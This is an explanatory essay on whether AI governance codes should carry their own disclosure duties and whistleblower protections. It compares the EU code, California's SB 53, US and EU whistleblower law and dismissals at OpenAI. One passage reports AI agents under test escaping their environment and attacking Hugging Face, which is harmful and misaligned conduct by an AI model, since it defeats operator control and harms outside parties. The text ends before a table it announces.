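# Should AI governance codes contain their own disclosure duties and whistleblower protections?

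## What are AI governance codes, disclosure duties and whistleblower protections?

An AI governance code, also called a code of practice, is a written set of commitments on AI development that companies sign or adopt. Most codes deal with the most capable models, which governments and many developers fear could attack computer networks, escape their operators' control or help someone make a biological weapon. Some codes have no legal force, while others give a company a recognised way to show that it complies with a law.

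Outsiders depend heavily on the developers for knowledge of these dangers, because the developers run most of the tests and hold the results. Disclosure duties and whistleblower protections can reduce that dependence. A disclosure duty requires a company to give information to a regulator, its customers or the public. A whistleblower protection shields a person who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through work. The policy question is whether codes should contain their own duties and protections or whether general law is enough. General law here means the whistleblower, employment, securities and contract law that legislators wrote without AI in mind.

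### Pledges and company frameworks

The loosest kind of code is the voluntary pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" models are the most capable at a given time). Each company promised to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the frameworks were to set out when a risk becomes intolerable, and in the extreme case the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The original announcement contains a fair amount on public transparency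 but nothing on staff who raise concerns. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted in that announcement, welcomed the pledge but added that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

The Seoul pledges built on older ones, including the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 governments issued in October 2023 for developers of advanced AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed a newer pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text is one page long and has four layers of safety controls, no penalties and no timeline, according to Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos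 attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it. Both companies had signed the EU's much longer code a year earlier, so a general dislike of codes is unlikely to be the reason.

A company's own safety framework is also a kind of code, which the company writes and adopts for itself. Its legal weight depends on where the company operates. Under the Seoul commitments, the framework is only a promise. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI-safety research non-profit METR, puts the maximum penalty at one million dollars per violation.

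### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is based on a law, the AI Act. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, like the models that run ChatGPT or Claude. *Article 56* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, directs the AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises providers of such models) to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. These should cover at least the duties in Article 53, on documentation and copyright, and Article 55, on the risks of the most advanced models. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have set common rules itself.

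The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting. Euronews (2024) reported at the time that three members of the European Parliament had asked the European Commission how it was choosing the chairs and had not yet received an answer. The work began in July 2024 and went through three rounds of consultation. The Commission counted more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states, who sent over 1,600 written submissions.

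The final text was published on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains the whistleblower commitments and most of the reporting on dangerous capabilities, applies only to models with "systemic risk". Computing effort is usually measured in floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, and the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 of them. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, exceeded this threshold, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Providers of such models must always assess four risks for each one: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.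 A provider of smaller models may sign this chapter voluntarily but doesn't have to, so the code's whistleblower commitments may not benefit its staff.

Kroet (2025) reported about 26 first signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has since listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the lower count does not prove that any did. Meta declined to sign.

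Signing the code changes how the European Commission supervises a company more than it changes the company's legal duties. The Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories adhere to the code. A company that doesn't sign, like Meta, must still comply with the Act, report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance by comparing them with the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. CSET describes the advantage of signing as a "presumption of conformity", but under the code itself, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act (quoted from the copy maintained by Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*).

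The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies that break the EU rules face fines of up to 3% of global turnover, whereas the White House accord has no legal force, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

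### How disclosure duties and whistleblower protections differ

The EU code sets different disclosure duties for different audiences. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory of the safety chapter sends the AI Office a report describing the model's risks and safeguards. Businesses that build products on the model receive technical documentation and can request more, which they should normally receive within 14 days. The signatory must also report serious incidents, such as a death, for which Kodama and Chen give a deadline of ten days. The public gets the least information. CSET points out that signatories publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions, which it thinks significantly reduces outside scrutiny.

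A company supplies all of this information about itself. A developer could omit a failed test, or describe it too favourably, and the official who reads the report might never find out. Three civil society groups raised a similar concern in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The groups had computing power and test results in mind. An employee who saw the test fail is another possible check, and one that would cost little, provided that she can speak without retaliation.

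Whistleblower protection has the opposite weakness, because it yields nothing until someone notices a problem and decides that reporting it is worth the trouble. It works better where disclosure duties exist, because a published framework gives staff a written standard to compare with what they see at work. Kodama and Chen include violations of the developer's own published safety policy among the breaches of SB 53 that California employees might report.

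Suppose an engineer discovers that her company released a model before finishing the biological-weapons tests in its safety framework. She could tell a manager or fill in an anonymous form that goes to the company's leadership. Both are internal channels, or routes for reporting inside the company. She could also use an external channel, which leads to a regulator or other outside authority, by writing to the California Attorney General or using the AI Office's online whistleblower tool.

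Her report is a protected disclosure if the law or a binding promise shields her from retaliation for making it. Retaliation means any harm done to a person for reporting, such as dismissing them or cancelling their shares. She is protected even if she was mistaken, perhaps because another team had completed the tests without telling her, as long as she had good grounds for her concern. This test of reasonable belief appears in slightly different words in both SB 53 and the EU code.

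Contracts can stop the engineer from speaking up in the first place. A non-disclosure agreement forbids a person to share a company's confidential information, and hers might bar her from showing test results to anyone outside the firm. These agreements have a legitimate use, since developers have real secrets to protect. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise the company, even if the criticism reveals no secrets. The engineer would be signing one if she resigned and accepted severance pay in return for never criticising her employer's safety record. The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements centred on such terms.

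### Four options for the rules

Governments and the drafters of codes have four broad options, and the engineer's position differs under each.

They can leave the matter to general law. California's Labor Code protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a statute or regulation, whether to a government agency or to someone at work with authority to correct it. According to Kodama and Chen, AI staff whose contracts fall under EU law have enforceable protection under the Whistleblowing Directive, the EU's general whistleblower law, from August 2026. This option needs no new drafting and covers workers in every industry. How much it helps the engineer depends on whether the early release broke a rule. If no law obliged her employer to finish the tests, she would be reporting a danger rather than a breach, and the Labor Code provision gives her little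 protection.

A code could instead restate the general law, so that signatories promise to respect protections that already bind them. This adds almost nothing to workers' legal rights, but it may still help, because staff cannot rely on a protection they have never heard of. The EU code addresses this problem by committing signatories to inform their workers every year of the company's whistleblower protection policy.

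Companies could also promise more in a code than the law requires. They might protect employees who report dangers that break no law, extend that protection to contractors, or give up non-disparagement agreements. The engineer would then have a promise to cite even if the release was lawful. Codes are easier to amend than statutes, and the AI Office plans to review the EU code at least every two years. But a company can refuse to sign, or sign and later withdraw. The Commission also describes the EU code as guidance that helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". Anyone who wants to add a protection to that code therefore has to show that it follows from the Act, or persuade companies to accept it voluntarily.

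The last option is an AI-specific statute, which binds AI developers whether or not they sign anything. SB 53 is the leading example. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations, and it bars them from using contracts to stop certain employees reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The engineer could rely on it without identifying any breach of law if she works in California and her job includes assessing or managing such risks. A sales colleague who came across the same test results would have to rely on the general Labor Code. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

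Governments can and do combine these options. California has both its general Labor Code and SB 53, while the EU has both a directive and a code. Disclosure duties and whistleblower protections can also come from different sources. A legislature could impose disclosure duties by statute and leave the protection of staff to ordinary employment law, or companies could accept new duties to protect staff in a code while the law sets what they must publish.

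## What does general whistleblower law already cover, and what does it miss?

Codes that leave whistleblower protection to general law rely on laws that differ greatly from place to place. An AI worker in Paris or Berlin now has broad protection for reporting breaches of the AI Act. One in San Francisco has reasonable protection if the danger she reports is also illegal, and much less if it isn't.

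### The federal patchwork in the United States

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law. Congress first protected federal employees, in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, and later extended protection to private-sector workers one subject at a time. Shimabukuro and Whitaker (2012), in *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*, counted at least 18 statutes that protect some private-sector workers. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the number of federal statutes with whistleblower provisions at over fifty.

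The best-known US whistleblower law, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, covers most career civil servants in the executive branch but not employees of private AI companies. It protects an unusually wide range of disclosures, including reports of a breach of law, gross mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A government scientist who tests a model could therefore report a danger that breaks no law, while the company engineer who built the model could not count on the same protection.

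The private-sector laws are much narrower. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) lists laws on age discrimination, money laundering, criminal antitrust violations and asbestos in schools, among other subjects. One asbestos statute from 1980 protects a school employee who tells the public about "any asbestos problem" in the buildings, even if no one has broken a rule. AI workers have nothing comparable in federal law. According to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises Congress on these laws, technology workers have no dedicated statute and have to see whether another law fits, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

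General whistleblower laws often fit AI risks poorly. The Occupational Safety and Health Act deals with hazards to workers, while Sarbanes-Oxley deals mainly with fraud against the shareholders of listed companies. An engineer whose employer skipped its biological-weapons tests is worried about neither. However, AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary from a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that American staff may qualify for protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if their information shows that the company materially misled shareholders. So the engineer might have a claim if her employer had told investors that it tests every model fully, but probably not if it had told them nothing, even though the danger to the public would be the same.

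Private staff can also gain federal whistleblower protection through government contracts. A pilot programme that began with the defence budget law for 2013 extended this protection to contractors, and Congress made it permanent in 2016, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how a government-led project to build very advanced AI might work. Two engineers with the same concerns could have different rights if only one works on a federal contract.

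Even a worker who finds the right statute may run out of time. She has 30 days to file a retaliation claim under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, 180 days under the antitrust statute and three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act. Some laws require her to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal, but the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds warns that others place a heavier burden of proof on her.

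### California and New York

State law fills part of this gap. California Labor Code Section 1102.5 (full text on FindLaw) is far broader than the federal laws, because it protects employees who report breaches of federal, state or local rules on any subject. It also bars employers from punishing employees for refusing to take part in illegal activity, or merely on the suspicion that they are about to report something. An employer that retaliates owes the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. That sum is trivial for a leading AI developer, although a court can also award legal fees and other remedies.

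As the engineer's case showed, though, the section does not cover a danger that involves no violation. California's notice to employees, which appears in CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, adds unsafe working conditions, but only where they concern the safety or health of employees, so a model that could help a stranger make a pathogen would not count. The section also does not protect employees who go to journalists or the public.

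New York's law used to be narrower still. It protected employees only if they reported a violation of law that also created a substantial and specific danger to the public, according to the state appeal ruling in Counsel Stack's *Starikov v. CEVA Freight, LLC*. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law now requires either a violation or such a danger, as USLegal summarises it. The official text in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* also counts former employees and independent contractors as employees. Employers must post a notice of these rights where staff will see it, according to the copy on FindLaw.

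The engineer would therefore be better off in New York if her employer's early release was lawful. But a worker might struggle to prove a "substantial and specific" danger from AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that experts disagree about these risks and that their nature and timing are hard to determine in advance. The engineer knows that her employer skipped a test, but a court might ask her what specific danger resulted, and she would have needed the test to find out. The same paper cites a proposal that would cover her, because it would protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

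### The EU's Whistleblowing Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) is a single law that covers many subjects. It sets minimum standards that every member state must write into national law, and it protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, public health, nuclear safety and data protection. It also covers reports of acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without violating its letter, breaches that haven't happened yet but are very likely to, and attempts to conceal a breach.

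The Directive protects an equally wide range of people. It covers employees, self-employed workers, shareholders, board members, trainees and anyone working under a company's contractors or suppliers. It also covers former staff, job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the reporter's actions.

Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel. Member states must encourage people to use it first if the company can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation, but she may still go straight to a public authority. The company or authority receiving the report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and tell her within three months what it is doing about it. An authority can take six months to give this feedback in justified cases.

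The Directive treats going public as a fallback. It protects a person who does so after reporting to an authority, whether or not she reported internally first, if no appropriate action followed in time. She may go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach could be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage might be irreversible. A plan to publish a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make it work) might qualify, because nobody can recall them afterwards. She may also go public immediately if she reasonably expects retaliation for reporting to the authority, or if the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, perhaps because someone may destroy the evidence. In all these cases, she must still be reporting a broken rule, however serious the danger.

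The rule on the burden of proof may help workers most. Once a worker establishes that she made a report and then suffered harm, such as a dismissal or a bad reference, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation. The employer then has to prove that it had duly justified grounds. Under the American Whistleblower Protection Act, by contrast, the worker must show that her report contributed to the harm. Employers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for whistleblowing, so this difference could decide many cases.

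Protection depends on how well each member state has written the Directive into its own law. All of them had formally done so by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They add that a 2024 European Commission report found that several countries needed to improve their rules, including the measures against retaliation.

### Article 87 and the AI Office's reporting tool

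The Directive's original list of subjects did not include the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the Act has applied the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). For example, an employee at a provider of a model with systemic risk can now report poor cybersecurity as a breach of Article 55 (Koivula and Koch).

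Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the EU kept this date for the Act's general application, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules for certain high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. The delay matters to whistleblowers because a company can't breach those rules before they apply.

The AI Office opened an external reporting channel in November 2025, about eight months before the new legal protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began. During those months, their main safeguard was confidentiality, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). Some reports were already legally protected because the Directive covered related subjects such as product safety and information security.

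The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or to certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Workers can write in any official EU language and attach documents, and they can remain anonymous even while answering officials' questions through a secure inbox. According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, tells the worker within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, and reports back on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

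The tool accepts reports that Article 87 does not cover. The Commission, as AIWI quotes it, also welcomes information about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The engineer could use the tool to report a danger that breaks no rule, and officials might find her report valuable. But if her employer worked out who had written it, Article 87 would give her no claim. She would be relying on her anonymity, which may be hard to keep if only five people knew about the test.

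Officials can act on the reports they receive, since their enforcement powers allow them to demand documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But only three staff members receive whistleblower reports, and the unit that would use the new powers has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). AIWI calls the reporting tool's confidentiality rules promising but says it cannot verify them in practice. AIWI isn't a neutral judge, because it advised on drafting those rules.

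A worker could go to a national authority instead. Koivula and Koch expected this route to offer the strongest protection, although the Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as people who use national external channels. National authorities may also be less prepared. Gao (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*) that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for enforcing the AI Act by March 2026.

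### Dangers that break no law

The engineer's problem, a danger that breaks no law, is the widest gap in general law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, gives a similar example, a release that doesn't follow the protocol in the developer's own safety policy. The report suggests that policymakers consider protecting a broader range of disclosures, and it points to how cybersecurity treats people who report flaws in good faith.

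A law that protects only reports of what an employee reasonably believes is a violation has an odd result, because it can favor employees who know less about the law. An engineer who reasonably but wrongly thinks a release was illegal is protected when reporting its danger, but a colleague who reports the same danger knowing that the release was lawful is not.

In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that disclosing this is in the public interest, even if nobody has broken a law. The Act is relevant to AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The EU Directive does not bind the UK, which left the EU's legal order at the end of 2020, a year before member states had to implement the Directive.

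Defenders of general law can fairly reply that new AI statutes are shrinking the gap. Whenever a legislature makes dangerous conduct illegal, existing whistleblower laws cover it without amendment. *The California Report* appeared in June 2025, before SB 53 required large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. The release in its example would now probably violate California law if the skipped protocol was part of such a framework. Both the engineer and a colleague in sales could then rely on Section 1102.5, which applies to every employee and every state statute. The EU has gone further in some respects. As Xinhua reports, providers of the most advanced models must now take measures against risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. An employee who sees her company ignore one of these risks can report an infringement.

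This reply considerably weakens the case for a separate promise in a code, at least for large developers in California and the EU, but it doesn't remove it. A company writes its own safety framework, so it can avoid some violations by promising less. Smaller developers may fall below the thresholds in the new statutes, and many American states have no such statute. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether EU protection covers risks that arise only from internal deployment, where a company uses a powerful model itself without releasing it. Legislators can also only write rules about dangers they have heard of, and an insider's report is most valuable when the danger is new.

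### Contractors and outside testers

AI developers rely on many people who are not their employees, including freelance specialists who try to make a model misbehave before its release. Whistleblower law protects these people inconsistently. California's Section 1102.5 protects employees, and it counts businesses that use workers supplied by a labour contractor as employers. Some agency staff may therefore qualify, but a freelance tester would struggle to do so. New York and EU law cover freelance testers. Federal protection varies by subject. The antitrust statute, for example, protects contractors, subcontractors and agents.

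*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that covering contractors and third parties might require developers to add reporting channels and legal frameworks. This seems a modest burden for companies that already run a channel for employees, and contractors may see failures that permanent staff miss.

Independent researchers are harder to protect because they don't work for the developer. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds observes that most federal whistleblower laws give no rights outside employment. These researchers usually study a model through the same public access as any customer, under terms of service that often prohibit safety research. A developer that dislikes their findings can close their accounts or threaten to sue. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour that would protect good-faith testers,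 as some companies already protect people who look for security flaws.

The EU Directive helps some outside testers. It treats the early termination of a contract for services as retaliation, so it protects the staff of a testing firm hired by a developer. A researcher who simply buys access is less certain to be protected, because she must have learned of the breach in a work-related context. She could use the AI Office's separate complaints tool, which is open to everyone. But *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, explains that these complaints are not anonymous and must concern an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly.

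### Staff in other countries

Many of the leading developers are American, and many of their staff work under American contracts. AIWI reads the Directive as protecting people from retaliation only if their contracts fall under EU law. An employee in California can use the AI Office's tool and will benefit from its confidentiality, but on this reading EU law does not protect her if her employer identifies and dismisses her.

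Protection is less clear for someone who works in Europe under a foreign contract. Koivula and Koch write that EU law must govern the professional relationship, yet they also say that a person based in the EU with a non-EU contract is still protected when reporting breaches of EU law. That is hard to reconcile with AIWI's account, even though Koch founded AIWI. The Directive's article on who is protected has no rule about foreign contracts. An American company's employee in Dublin or Zurich would be wise to ask a lawyer before reporting.

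California law may not protect the Californian employee either. Section 1102.5 does not cover the AI Act, so it seems she would need to report conduct that breaks an American rule as well as the European one. If her company had neglected a risk that only the AI Act requires it to address, she could have a valid report for the AI Office but no protection in Europe or the United States.

### Fear of confidentiality agreements

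Nearly everyone who works on an advanced model has signed a non-disclosure agreement. In the EU, such an agreement cannot lawfully stop a protected report. The Directive frees a whistleblower from liability for breaking a restriction on disclosure, even if she reveals trade secrets, as long as she reasonably believed this was necessary to reveal a breach. No contract can waive her rights, and member states must penalise companies that hinder reporting or bring vexatious lawsuits against whistleblowers.

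American law has more gaps. An SEC rule forbids agreements that impede reports to the agency, but it covers only securities matters. California's Section 1102.5 bars employers from adopting policies that stop employees reporting violations to the authorities, but it does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. An AI company could try to classify test results, training methods or safety flaws as trade secrets, and an employee may not know in advance whether a court would agree.

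A company can also deter people from blowing the whistle by bringing a lawsuit that it would lose. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds warns that private-sector whistleblowers face retaliatory lawsuits, such as defamation suits, and that the cost of a long legal fight can make it harder for them to defend themselves. Most protections against retaliation cover actions at work, such as demotion, but not these lawsuits.

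Workers may stay silent even when the law protects them, because they are unsure what their confidentiality agreements forbid. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on how outside reviewers could check whether developers follow their own frameworks, warns that employees might fear that speaking to the reviewers would breach their contracts. The paper recommends that managers explain what the agreements cover. One insider at a leading developer told AIWI that a dedicated channel would be valuable if staff could "feel certain that sharing information through it is both authorized and appropriate". The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards* go further and call for every policy that restricts employees' speech to state that whistleblowing rights remain unaffected, which a company can do in its contracts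 whether or not the law requires it.

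## How have AI companies treated staff who raise concerns?

Much of the fear of confidentiality agreements comes from a 2024 dispute at OpenAI, which people on both sides of the debate over codes still cite. Several developers have since adopted better whistleblower policies. In 2026 OpenAI fired four people who had raised safety concerns, though it says it fired each of them for unrelated reasons.

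### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

This threat works on former staff, whom a company can no longer dismiss. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that equity makes up a large part of the pay at many leading developers. Staff usually can't sell it on an open market, so they often depend on sales that the company controls. Someone who offends the company could lose years of past earnings as well as a job.

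Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety-minded researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, with nearly $2 million of equity at stake. That August he told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) but was not ready for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

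Within days of the first press reports about the agreements in May, OpenAI said it would not take equity from people who declined to sign, dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and released most former employees from promises they had already made.

This reversal was quick and required no regulator, court or code, which is a fair point for people who doubt that codes need whistleblower clauses. But it did require an employee willing to lose nearly $2 million. People who had signed earlier could not have told a journalist about the agreement without breaking it, so the terms might easily have stayed secret for years longer.

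### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that about half withheld their names and that the prominent researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

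Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the whistleblowers accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. The lack of detail is a good reason not to treat their letter as proof of recklessness, but it is a weaker objection to their requests, since people who have signed confidentiality agreements can't safely give details.

VentureBeat reported that the signatories wanted AI companies to commit to four principles. Companies have responded very differently to each.

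The signatories asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits. OpenAI had already largely conceded this. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment by a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The researcher Jacob Coxon publicly accused the leading developers of "gaming with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026).

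Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded Meta's defence that she signed voluntarily and must keep her word. AI researchers at Meta who are considering speaking out have probably heard of the case, although it does not concern AI safety.

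The letter also called for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, with regulators and with an independent expert body. Companies have built parts of this. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had given only Anthropic full marks for an anonymous system that lets investigators and the person reporting a concern write to each other. It gave OpenAI and Google full marks, and Anthropic zero, for a separate route for complaints about senior executives. No company did well on both, although someone who wants to report the chief executive particularly needs anonymity.

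Another request was for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns, even publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets. OpenAI seemed for a while to have come close to this. In September 2026, its researcher Mikita Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy" to be allowed to say so. Few companies would tolerate such posts, but within a month OpenAI had fired both men.

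Finally, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. This was their boldest request, because employers would have to accept a breach of confidentiality. On a similar test in the index, Google scores ten out of ten, OpenAI scores five, and every other company, including Anthropic, scores zero. Google's score is based on its survey answers because the company does not publish its policy.

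### Dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised concerns about child safety and that the company dismissed her within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

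Nobody has established that this was retaliation. The public evidence is mainly the timing, and a company may dismiss someone for genuine misconduct soon after an unrelated argument. It would help to know whether the discrimination complaint came before her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other staff accused of the same thing, but outsiders can't see those records. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, accept that almost no one can prove retaliation in her case. They think this difficulty sends a message to everyone still at the company.

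A larger dispute followed in the autumn. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They were Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had also posted about safety. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the outside safety group Redwood Research, were set to delete messages automatically. OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

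The three fired safety researchers say that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company, and that the company punished them for speaking out about safety. In an open letter, they warned that their dismissals might have a chilling effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI answered the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

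The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an employee can break a rule about handling information, perhaps by discussing work in an app that deletes messages, without giving away a secret. The more important question is whether OpenAI would have fired a less critical employee for the same conduct. The company had reason to worry about security, since the dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But nobody outside the company can compare this case with similar ones.

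It may also have been hard to tell permitted conversations from forbidden ones. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research in for six days to investigate. Korbak says he was the company's technical contact for that investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). If so, talking to outside evaluators had recently been part of his job.

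Even if the three did share safety information, the law probably didn't protect them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted by Nolan, points out that California's protection doesn't cover disclosures to private outside groups. He thinks this is probably right, but says it doesn't settle whether OpenAI acted acceptably. OpenAI's own policy may not have helped them either. Months before the firings, the Future of Life Institute gave the policy zero for protecting reports to specialist AI safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google got ten.

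Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the three fired staff had shared, why sharing it was a fireable offence, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November.

Their letter also describes a failure that involved no dismissal. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the lawmakers, who cite The New York Times. If this account is right, the warning reached the right people but achieved little. A duty to investigate it and give a reasoned answer might have helped, whereas a promise not to retaliate would not have.

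### How the companies' policies compare

In 2025, AIWI called on AI companies to publish their whistleblower policies. At the time, OpenAI was the only major developer that had done so, and it had acted under public pressure. Anthropic has since published its policy. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that Google had become more open about its policy. However, that openness consists largely of answers to the institute's survey. Meta, the only one of the five American companies that had ignored the survey, answered it in 2026.

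The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. It rated nine companies' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, taken mostly from the EU Directive and two sets of international guidelines. The table shows each company's ratings on four of these criteria and its overall average.

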